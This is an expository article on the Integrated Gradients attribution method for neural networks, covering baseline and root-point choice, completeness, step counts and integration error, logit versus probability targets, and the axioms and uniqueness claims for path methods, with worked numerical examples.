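# Integrated Gradients: the choice of baseline, and how the method compares with Taylor expansion at a root point

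## Crediting a prediction to input features, and why a reference point is needed

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model computes a score from many input numbers, called features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings of a weather station. An attribution gives each feature a number that measures how much it contributed to that score. Two well-known attribution methods for neural networks are Integrated Gradients, which researchers at Google published in 2017, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which a group based mainly in Berlin published in 2015.

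Both methods compare the prediction with the model's output at a second input, the reference point, which the user has to choose. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method that splits a prediction into a sum of contributions needs a reference point, whether or not the user notices it. They also warn against reading the contributions as causes. An attribution describes what the model computes from its inputs, and turning it into a claim about the world requires further assumptions about the data.

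### Linear models

In a linear model the score is a weighted sum, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the weights wᵢ and the constant b come from training. The natural measure of feature i's contribution is wᵢxᵢ, the amount it adds to the score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* gives this transparency as one of the main reasons linear models are so common in the sciences.

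A feature's weight alone would be a poor measure of its contribution to a prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the model C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, which predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments. The weights show where an extra dollar would earn the most. But if the investor puts $20,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, then $21,000 of the final $31,000 comes from x₁ and only $10,000 from x₂, although x₂ has nearly ten times the weight. Ancona and colleagues call the weights a local attribution because they describe the effect of a tiny change in the current input. The dollar amounts are a global attribution in their terms, because they describe each feature's effect relative to a baseline.

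The constant b belongs to no feature. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives each of the n features an equal share, b/n, so that the contributions add up to the score exactly. If we leave b out instead, the contributions add up to f(x) − b, which equals f(x) − f(0) because b is the model's output when every feature is zero. Multiplying weight by value therefore already compares the input with an input of all zeros.

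Crediting a feature with its weight times its value is reasonable for investments, because zero dollars means no investment. For temperature, this credit depends on the scale. If a linear model is rewritten to take kelvins instead of degrees Celsius, with b adjusted to match, the weight and every prediction stay the same, but weight times value changes because the zero of the scale has moved by 273 degrees. Measuring from a stated reference point x' removes this dependence. Feature i then receives wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ'), which is the same on both scales as long as x' stands for the same temperature.

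### Gradients, ReLUs and linear regions

A neural network has no single weight per feature. The closest equivalent is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed gradients of the class probability as explanations of single predictions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to a deep image classifier, where one backward pass through the network gives a derivative for every pixel. They argued that close to a given image, the class score is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights.

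Replacing the weights with the gradient turns weight times value into gradient × input, the output's derivative with respect to feature i, taken at the input and multiplied by xᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box* that this product approximates how much the output would change if the input went to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same along the way. Zero is again the unstated reference point.

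The accuracy of the estimate depends on how far from the input the slope stays valid, which can be determined exactly for ReLU networks, a very common kind. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. A ReLU network alternates these units with weighted sums. As long as no unit switches between its two states, the network behaves as a linear function plus a constant, and its gradient stays the same. A connected set of inputs with the same gradient is called a linear region.

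Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in use. A small network in their paper has three regions under some definitions and seven under another. Some authors count patterns of active and inactive units, while others consider only the function that the network computes. The difference rarely matters for attribution. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) explains that, except at exceptional settings of the weights, regions with different patterns also have different slopes, so both ways of counting pick out the same regions. The important point for attribution is that a gradient is exact inside its own region and contains no information about the network's slope in any other.

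### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, the Google researchers behind Integrated Gradients, showed how badly this can go wrong with a single feature and a single ReLU. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

For x below 1, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x and has slope 1. From x = 1 upwards, the ReLU outputs zero, so f(x) stays at 1 and has slope 0. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature, x, must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient × input gives x an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0.

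This flattening is called saturation. The feature has already had its effect, so a little more or less of it makes no difference. The ReLU in the example is inactive at the input, but an inactive unit can still be relevant to the result. Shrikumar and colleagues give a case with two features, in which the network outputs 0.5 when both features are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. The output is lower at the second input because a ReLU has dropped from 2 to 0, yet the derivatives with respect to both features are zero there.

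Toy functions prove only that the failure is possible. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), an earlier paper by the same Google team, gives evidence that it happens in practice. The team tested a 22-layer image classifier with the GoogLeNet architecture on thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They scaled the brightness of each photograph from zero up to its real value and recorded the score of the top class. The score flattened out for all thirty, and for most of them it did so by the time the image had a fifth of its brightness. The classifier's final step squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1, which could have explained the result, but the scores before that step flattened too, and so did the activations of intermediate layers.

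One photograph in the same paper shows the consequence. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, and most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. The classification therefore did not need those pixels, despite their large gradients.

There is good reason to expect this pattern elsewhere, although the sample was only thirty images and one network from 2016. A photograph of a camera still shows a camera at a fifth of its brightness, so a good classifier should give it nearly the same score. This kind of saturation is therefore not a defect in the network. The team guessed that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, better training would not remove the saturation.

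Bach and colleagues had already raised an objection that applies with or without saturation. A function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there. For example, adding 5 to every output of a model leaves the gradient unchanged. Following the gradient also may not lead to the nearest input with a different classification, because it may lead towards a local optimum where the classification is still the same.

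### Compared with what?

The gradient is a good measure of sensitivity to small changes, and computing it requires no second input. Measuring a feature's contribution does require one, because we have to compare the output with what it would have been without the feature, and "without the feature" has to be defined. Sundararajan and colleagues include a reference point in their definition of attribution because people who blame a cause for an outcome compare that outcome, at least implicitly, with one in which the cause was absent.

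Research on everyday explanation also suggests that a reference point is needed. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a woman, Elizabeth, who feels hot and opens a door. Whether her feeling hot explains what she did depends on the alternative, even though nothing about Elizabeth changes. It explains why she opened the door rather than keeping it shut, but not why she opened it rather than switching on the air conditioning, since the heat would have been just as good a reason for that.

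The example of Sarpong and Commey has a numerical counterpart. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and let the input be (1, 1), so that the output is 1. Compared with (0, 0), both features have changed by the same amount and play the same part in the function, so Integrated Gradients gives each of them 1/2. Compared with (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, and it receives all the credit, giving attributions of (0, 1). The model and the prediction are the same in both cases. The output is also 0 at both reference points, so requiring a zero output there does not determine which one to use. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for use in the earth sciences, treats an explicit reference as a possible advantage because it records the comparison being made along with the resulting attributions.

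The two methods use different names for the reference point and different criteria for choosing it. In Integrated Gradients it is called the baseline, a single input x' from which the method starts. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, so that the attribution reflects the input and not the baseline. For photographs they use a black image.

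In the Berlin work, the reference point is a root point, an input at which the function is exactly zero. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose positive scores mean that an object is present and whose negative scores mean that it is absent, so a root point is an input about which the classifier is maximally uncertain. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), which introduced that method, instead assumes a score that never falls below zero, and a root point is then an input without the object. In the paper's example, a photograph of a building among trees, a good root point is the same photograph with only the building blurred. Such a root point has to stay close to one particular photograph, so it can't be used for a whole collection as a black baseline can.

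A reference point x′ fixes the total to be divided among the features. An attribution satisfies completeness if its entries add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the reference point. In the relevance literature, which grew out of the Berlin work, the same requirement is called conservation. At a root point, where f(x′) = 0, the total is f(x). The entries of gradient × input can add up to too little or too much. In the ReLU example they sum to 0 when the total should be 1, and for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) each feature gets 1, which makes 2 when the output is 1. Completeness is still a weak test. Montavon and colleagues note that one could spread the score evenly over all pixels of an image, or assign all of it to the first pixel, and satisfy completeness either way.

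### Two ways of using a reference point

The first-order Taylor expansion, a standard tool of calculus, connects the outputs at two inputs by way of a gradient:

f(x) = f(x') + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x') · (xᵢ − xᵢ') + ε

The prediction is the output at the reference point, plus one product for each feature, plus a remainder ε. Each product is the feature's slope at the reference point times the distance the feature has moved from that point. The remainder is everything that a straight-line extrapolation misses. For a linear model, ε is zero and the products are wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ').

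If x' is a root point, f(x') is zero and the products can serve directly as the attribution. Bach and colleagues described this option in July 2015, in the paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for passing the score backwards through a network. Choosing among those rules was largely a matter of judgement. In December 2015, Montavon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, tried to give the rules a theoretical basis with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which applies the Taylor expansion neuron by neuron.

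In 2016 and 2017, the Google team developed a different method, Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the same distance, xᵢ − xᵢ', by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The idea has a precedent in the economics of cost sharing. Researchers are still developing variants of the method. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces one and lists more than a dozen others, many of which change the baseline or the path.

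On the functions above, the two calculations come out as follows.

| Function and input | Reference point | Amount to share out | Average gradient × distance | Gradient at reference point × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁x₂, (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |
| x₁x₂, (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and 1/2 × 2 gives the correct total of 1. Using only the slope at 0, which is 1, gives 2, so the remainder must be −1. For the product x₁x₂, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero and credits neither feature, but the gradient at (1, 0) gives the same answer as the average. All three reference points are roots, so a single gradient can be right, too large or zero depending on which root the user picks. Deep Taylor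 Decomposition is meant to keep such errors small by expanding one neuron at a time, since a suitable root should be easier to find for a single neuron.

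## Integrated Gradients step by step

Integrated Gradients uses the gradient at every point between the baseline and the input, so it doesn't leave a remainder as a Taylor expansion does by using the gradient at only one point. The formula for Integrated Gradients follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and the chain rule.

### Deriving the formula

As α increases from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline x' to the actual input x. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its baseline value and its actual value. If x is a photograph and x' is a black image, the points on the line are the same photograph at increasing brightness.

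Write h(α) for the model's output at each of these points, so that h(0) = f(x') and h(1) = f(x). Since h depends on a single number, the fundamental theorem of calculus applies, and the total change in h equals the integral of its slope:

f(x) − f(x') = ∫₀¹ h'(α) dα

All the features move at once as α grows, feature i at the constant speed xᵢ − xᵢ'. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum of their separate effects:

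h'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ') · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x'))

Now put the second equation into the first and integrate term by term. The distance xᵢ − xᵢ' does not depend on α, so it can stand outside the integral. Each term then belongs to exactly one feature, and Sundararajan and colleagues define that term as the feature's attribution:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ') · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα

The attributions satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(x'), because we obtained them by splitting that difference into parts. Attributions computed along other paths between the same two points also satisfy completeness, but they can divide that difference in other ways.

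The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i, since an integral over an interval of length 1 is an average. The factor in front of it is how much the feature changes from the baseline to the input. A feature with the same value in both therefore gets an attribution of zero, however steep the function is in that direction. If only one feature differs, it gets the whole change in output.

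Sundararajan and colleagues require sensitivity, a slightly weaker property that they derive from completeness: when only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a method could satisfy completeness and still credit a feature that never changed. Integrated Gradients cannot do this, because the factor xᵢ − xᵢ' is zero for such a feature.

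### When the proof holds

The original paper, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", states completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere and, in a footnote, also requires them to be continuous. "Almost everywhere" means that the points where the function isn't differentiable, such as the kinks of a ReLU network, take up no volume.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this condition is too weak. One counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero at almost every point. Integrating the slope therefore gives 0, when the attribution should be 1. Their other example is max(x, y), which has a kink along the line x = y. That line has no area, so the function is differentiable almost everywhere. But the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the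 line, where the partial derivatives don't exist.

Lerma and Lucas prove that completeness holds if the function is Lipschitz continuous and differentiable at almost every point on the path. Lipschitz continuous means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Ordinary ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous, and they also meet the second condition unless the path runs along a kink, which is unlikely with trained weights. Completeness still holds if the path only crosses a kink, because a single point contributes nothing to an integral.

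### A worked example

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ at the input (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The output rises from 0 to 12, so there are 12 units to share out. The points on the line are (2α, 3α), and the derivatives there are

∂f/∂x₁ = 2x₁x₂ = 2 · 2α · 3α = 12α²

∂f/∂x₂ = x₁² = (2α)² = 4α²

The integral of α² from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the average slopes are 4 and 4/3. Multiplying them by the distances 2 and 3 gives attributions of 8 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which add up to 12.

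Using the gradient at only one end of the line would not have given this answer. At the baseline, both derivatives are zero. At the input, they are 12 and 4, so gradient × input gives 24 and 12, which add up to 36, while the output is 12.

The feature x₁ receives twice as much attribution as x₂ because it is squared in the function. With the zero baseline, this ratio does not depend on the sizes of the two inputs. At (1, 12), where the output is also 12, the attributions are again 8 and 4. A different baseline can change the ratio.

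### The algorithm and its error

The integral usually has no convenient formula for a neural network, so Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with a sum over m equally spaced points. The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the output to explain, which must be a single number, and a baseline x'.
2. Choose a number of steps m and form the points x' + (k/m)(x − x') for k = 1, 2, …, m.
3. Run the network forwards and backwards at each point to get the gradient of the output with respect to every feature.
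4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − xᵢ'.
6. Add up the results and compare the total with f(x) − f(x'). If the gap is too large, increase m and start again from step 2.

Each point k/m is the right-hand end of one of the m intervals. In the example, both derivatives rise along the line, so they are largest at the right-hand end of each interval and the sum is too high. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each interval is far more accurate and needs the same number of gradient evaluations.

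| Rule | Gradients computed | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | – | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Right endpoint | 10 | 9.24 | 4.62 | 13.86 |
| Right endpoint | 100 | 8.12 | 4.06 | 12.18 |
| Midpoint | 10 | 7.98 | 3.99 | 11.97 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

For this function, the right-endpoint total is too high by 18/m + 6/m², and the midpoint total is too low by 3/m². Using ten times as many steps reduces the right-endpoint error about tenfold and the midpoint error a hundredfold.

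*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a general bound for the right-endpoint rule. With m steps, the error is at most L·d²/(2m), where d is the length of the path and L limits how fast the gradient can change along it. For the example with 10 steps, the bound is about 4.6 and the actual error is 1.86. A ReLU network has no such L because its gradient jumps at every kink, but each jump adds error only in the interval where it occurs, so the error still shrinks roughly as 1/m.

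Gauss–Legendre quadrature, the last rule in the table, uses unevenly spaced points and gives each its own weight. With m points, it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. The derivatives in the example have degree 2 in α, so two points (α ≈ 0.21 and α ≈ 0.79) are enough. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a common PyTorch implementation, uses this rule by default, with 50 points.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same fact to design the network in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. (Aumann–Shapley is economists' name for the formula.) The network handles graph data, such as molecules, and every operation in it is a polynomial. Each block at most doubles the degree, so a network with four blocks has degree at most 16, its derivatives have degree at most 15, and eight points are enough. In their tests,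 the error at eight points fell to the level of ordinary rounding. Accuracy was within a percentage point of a standard network's on four of the five benchmarks and higher on the fifth, though on three of the five, training took at least twice as many passes through the data. The guarantee covers only models built this way, which excludes ReLU networks and outputs expressed as probabilities.

### What the completeness check can detect

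Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advised developers to check the total each time, which takes little extra computation because it needs only the outputs at the two ends of the line. On x₁²x₂, the right-endpoint rule needs 31 steps to get within 5%.

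Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of all the features' summed contributions. Errors in individual features can cancel, so if one attribution is 3 too high and another 3 too low, the total is still correct. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, therefore treat the gap as a lower bound on the true error. In the worked example, the right-endpoint rule inflates both attributions by 15.5%, which preserves their ratio, but only because both derivatives grow as α².

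A stricter test is to repeat the calculation with more steps and check whether the individual attributions change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, reports the correlation between attributions at m steps and at 2m steps alongside the completeness gap. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides credit among routes through the network's units instead of among input features, and uses each route's value at 512 steps as the reference. On 1,012 images of one class, the completeness gap was already under 1% of the output change at 8 steps. The individual contributions needed more steps to settle, but by 64 steps their errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

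### How many steps current models need

The number of steps needed varies so much between models that no single default is safe. In one case from *GNN-VIEW*, 4 steps recovered 99.42% of the change in a temperature forecast. With 4 steps, the gap between the total attribution and the forecast change still varied considerably across other forecasts, and *GNN-VIEW* recommends 8 steps on a local graphics processor.

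Image classifiers can need far more steps. Swain and Singhi tested Inception-v3, a standard image network, on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. The average gap was 71% at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128, still above the 5% target. The gradients changed fastest at around a tenth of full brightness, where the network first recognises the image. Most evenly spaced points are therefore wasted on the brighter part of the line, where saturation has already set in.

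Swain and Singhi therefore used 200 images to measure where the gradients change fastest, and placed the points more densely there for all later images. This cut the gap at 16 steps from 71% to 40%, but at 128 steps it made almost no difference (6.6% against 6.5%). *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes 200 steps with a black baseline as standard practice for images.

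Language models tend to need the most steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. Models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families levelled off at around 500. A Qwen model converged more slowly and less steadily, and the researchers used 1,000 for it.

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to m, although a computer can process many steps in parallel. One way to reduce the computation is to use many steps only where the integral is difficult to approximate. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of how to explain uncertainty in language models, uses 512 steps for 123 of its 128 references and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, whereas using 2,048 steps for every reference would take 262,144. The researchers did not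 run the full version, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lost by using fewer steps.

For some models, extra steps do not close the gap. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied the method to OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Along the line from baseline to input, the router switches from one expert to another and the output jumps. The gradients do not capture these jumps, and a function with jumps isn't Lipschitz continuous, so the completeness proof does not apply. The median gap over 60 questions was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200.

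Nguyen then fixed the router's choices to those it had made for the real input. The median gap now shrank steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200, so routing is evidently the main cause of the gap, but not the only one. However, the attributions now describe a slightly different model, one that never switches experts.

The ranking of the tokens can still be useful when the gap is large. Nguyen removed tokens in order of attribution and measured the fall in the model's score. This order beat random orders for 91% of the targets, and adding tokens back in order of attribution beat random orders for 78%. The size of the gap was only weakly related to either result. For this model, the attributions can help to find the tokens that matter, but they can't be read as shares of the output.

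### Which output to attribute

A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by computing e^(z_c) for each class c and dividing it by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Integrated Gradients can be applied to a class's logit, its probability or the logarithm of that probability. These are different functions of the input and have different gradients.

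Suppose a model has two classes with logits z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂. The feature x₂ raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect which class wins or by how much. For the input (1, 5) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients explains class 1 as follows.

| Output explained | Change from baseline | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Log-probability | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |

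Most of the credit for the logit goes to a feature that is irrelevant to the classification. Lerma and Lucas (2023) describe the general problem in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the logits' gradients completely. Two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical predictions and very different logit attributions. This doesn't strictly violate implementation invariance, since the two networks' logits are different functions, but it matters to anyone who regards the probabilities as the model's output.

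The usual argument for using logits instead of probabilities is that probabilities saturate, or flatten out, near 0 and 1, so their gradients vanish there. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) computes Integrated Gradients on the logit for this reason. Lerma and Lucas argue that vanishing gradients are much less of a problem for methods that add up gradients along a whole path, and they recommend probabilities for such methods. However, if the probability rises only on a short stretch of the path, integrating its gradient accurately takes many steps.

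Probabilities and log-probabilities can also give different attributions. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so the log-probability gives more weight to the part of the line where the probability is still small. Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens in 120 questions using each of the three outputs, with everything else fixed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability.

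*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attribution methods on models that respond to a planted trigger, so the decisive pixels are known in advance. It finds that integration-based methods do better on logits, which goes against the advice of Lerma and Lucas. However, methods based on class activation maps, which use the outputs of a late layer of the network, tend to do better on probabilities.

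Papers differ on whether to attribute the probability or the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues define the method for outputs between 0 and 1 and attribute probabilities in their translation example, whereas Sarpong and Commey attribute the logit. The contributions add up to a change in probability only if the function being integrated includes the softmax, as it does in *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's prediction among its layers.

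### The first applications

The 2017 paper applied the method to five kinds of network. One of them graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. With a black image as the baseline, the attributions in the published example fell on a few small spots that appeared to be lesions. The researchers marked the lesions visible to a human eye for comparison. The edges of the lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones, so the researchers concluded that the network focused on the boundaries. They hoped such maps would help specialists decide borderline cases, but a single image can't establish how reliable the maps are.

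In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they require, Integrated Gradients gave most of the credit to sensible phrases such as "how many". But it also revealed a flaw, because the network treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question, an accident of the training data.

The most useful finding came from networks that predict whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein, from a description of its atoms and pairs of atoms. The baseline set all of these descriptions to zero. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%, which is chemically plausible. In a second network with a different design, several atoms in the same molecule received exactly the same attribution even though they had different neighbours. An atom's surroundings ought to affect its role, so the researchers checked the architecture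 and found that the network did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs. As a result, all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically, whatever was at the other end of those bonds.

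## The choice of path: axioms, uniqueness and alternatives to the straight line

The straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. The features could also change one after another, or some early and others late, and each path divides the same total differently among them. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with axioms, properties that they thought every attribution method should have. They argued that only methods that follow a path satisfy the axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Both steps of this argument turned out to have gaps.

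### One formula for every path

Let γ(α) be any continuous path with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x, possibly with corners. The path method for γ gives feature i the attribution

Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ'(α) dα

At each point on the path, the formula multiplies the slope of the output with respect to feature i by the rate at which feature i changes. On the straight line this rate is always xᵢ − xᵢ', so the formula reduces to Integrated Gradients.

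All path methods satisfy completeness under the same conditions as the straight line, because the same chain-rule argument applies to any path. They also satisfy implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues used this axiom to rule out layer-wise relevance propagation, which can give such networks different attributions.

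The division of the total does depend on the path. For f = x₁²x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the straight line gave 8 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. If x₁ changes first instead, the output stays at 0 while x₂ is 0, so x₁ gets nothing, and x₂ gets all 12 when it rises to 3. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets all 12. Lerma and Lucas show this geometrically for x₁x₂ on paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution of x₁ is the area under the path in the unit square, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The areas always add up to 1, but a suitable path can give x₁ any share.

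### The axioms

Besides completeness and implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues use four axioms.

- Sensitivity: a feature that alone accounts for a change in output gets some credit, as x must in 1 − ReLU(1 − x).
- Dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets zero. If f(x₁, x₂) = x₁², then x₂ gets nothing.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. If a forecast is the average of two models, its attributions are the average of theirs.
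- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they get equal attributions. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), each must get 1/2.

Any path that does not depend on the model satisfies dummy and linearity, because partial derivatives do. Sensitivity also holds if the path is monotone, meaning that no feature ever moves away from its final value, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it can fail otherwise. For example, with f = x₁(1 − x₂), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), only x₁ differs, and the output rises from 0 to 1. A non-monotone path could raise x₂ to 1, then raise x₁ to 1, and finally lower x₂ back to 0. The output changes only in the last stage, so x₂ receives an attribution of 1 and x₁ receives 0.

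### Cost sharing and Friedman's theorem

Economists had already studied the same problem as a question of how to share costs. Several participants use a common service, participant i demands an amount xᵢ, and f(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 method for dividing this cost is the same as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. It raises all demands from zero in fixed proportions and charges each participant its demand times the average marginal cost of that demand along the way.

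In 2004, Eric Friedman proved that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity exactly when it is an average of one or more monotone path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks and concluded that path methods are the only ones that satisfy these axioms and implementation invariance.

### Two answers for min(x₁, x₂)

Even if that conclusion held, it would leave many methods to choose from. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Here x₁ and x₂ could be stocks of two parts, and f the number of complete kits they can make, which is one for this input.

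The straight line consists of the points (α, 3α), where x₁ is always smaller than x₂. The slope with respect to x₁ is therefore 1 along the whole line, and the slope with respect to x₂ is 0. Integrated Gradients gives 1 × 1 = 1 to x₁ and 3 × 0 = 0 to x₂.

The Shapley–Shubik method changes the features one at a time and averages over all possible orders. If x₁ changes first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets the whole unit. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets it, so each feature gets 1/2 on average. The two methods also differ on other functions, as the attributions (x₁, x₂) below show.

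| Route from (0, 0) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | x₁²x₂ at (2, 3) | (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | (0, 1) | (0, 12) | (1, 63) |
| x₂ first | (1, 0) | (12, 0) | (37, 27) |
| Average of both orders (Shapley–Shubik) | (1/2, 1/2) | (6, 6) | (19, 45) |
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | (1, 0) | (8, 4) | (16, 48) |

Both answers for the minimum make sense. Integrated Gradients credits the scarce part because one more of the other would not produce another kit, while Shapley–Shubik credits both parts because neither makes a kit alone. Removing a feature can therefore change the output even if Integrated Gradients gives it an attribution of zero. Without x₂, for example, the output would fall to 0.

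The axioms give no reason to prefer either method, because both methods satisfy all of them. Symmetry does not distinguish them either, because x₁ and x₂ have different values in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

They do have practical objections to Shapley–Shubik. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible pixel orders, and even a single order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, against 20 to 300 for Integrated Gradients. The method also evaluates mixtures of baseline and input that may be unlike anything in the training data. But Integrated Gradients can react abruptly to small changes in the input. For the function min(x₁, x₂), it gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1), whereas Shapley–Shubik gives 1/2 to each variable at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common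 class of functions for which Integrated Gradients can be hypersensitive to the input.

### The gaps in the uniqueness claims

Friedman's theorem applies only to smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall when a demand rises, and only to methods that never assign a negative cost share. Lundstrom and colleagues show that these conditions matter because a network's output can fall as well as rise. A method for networks must therefore allow negative attributions, which also allows paths that turn back.

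Suppose f = x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1/2). A path that raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ to 1/2 gives attributions of 1 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂. This method satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. But it can't be an average of monotone path methods, because monotone path methods never give a negative attribution when the function never decreases along the way. The 2017 claim is therefore false as it stands, and the same gap undermines two uniqueness claims from 2020.

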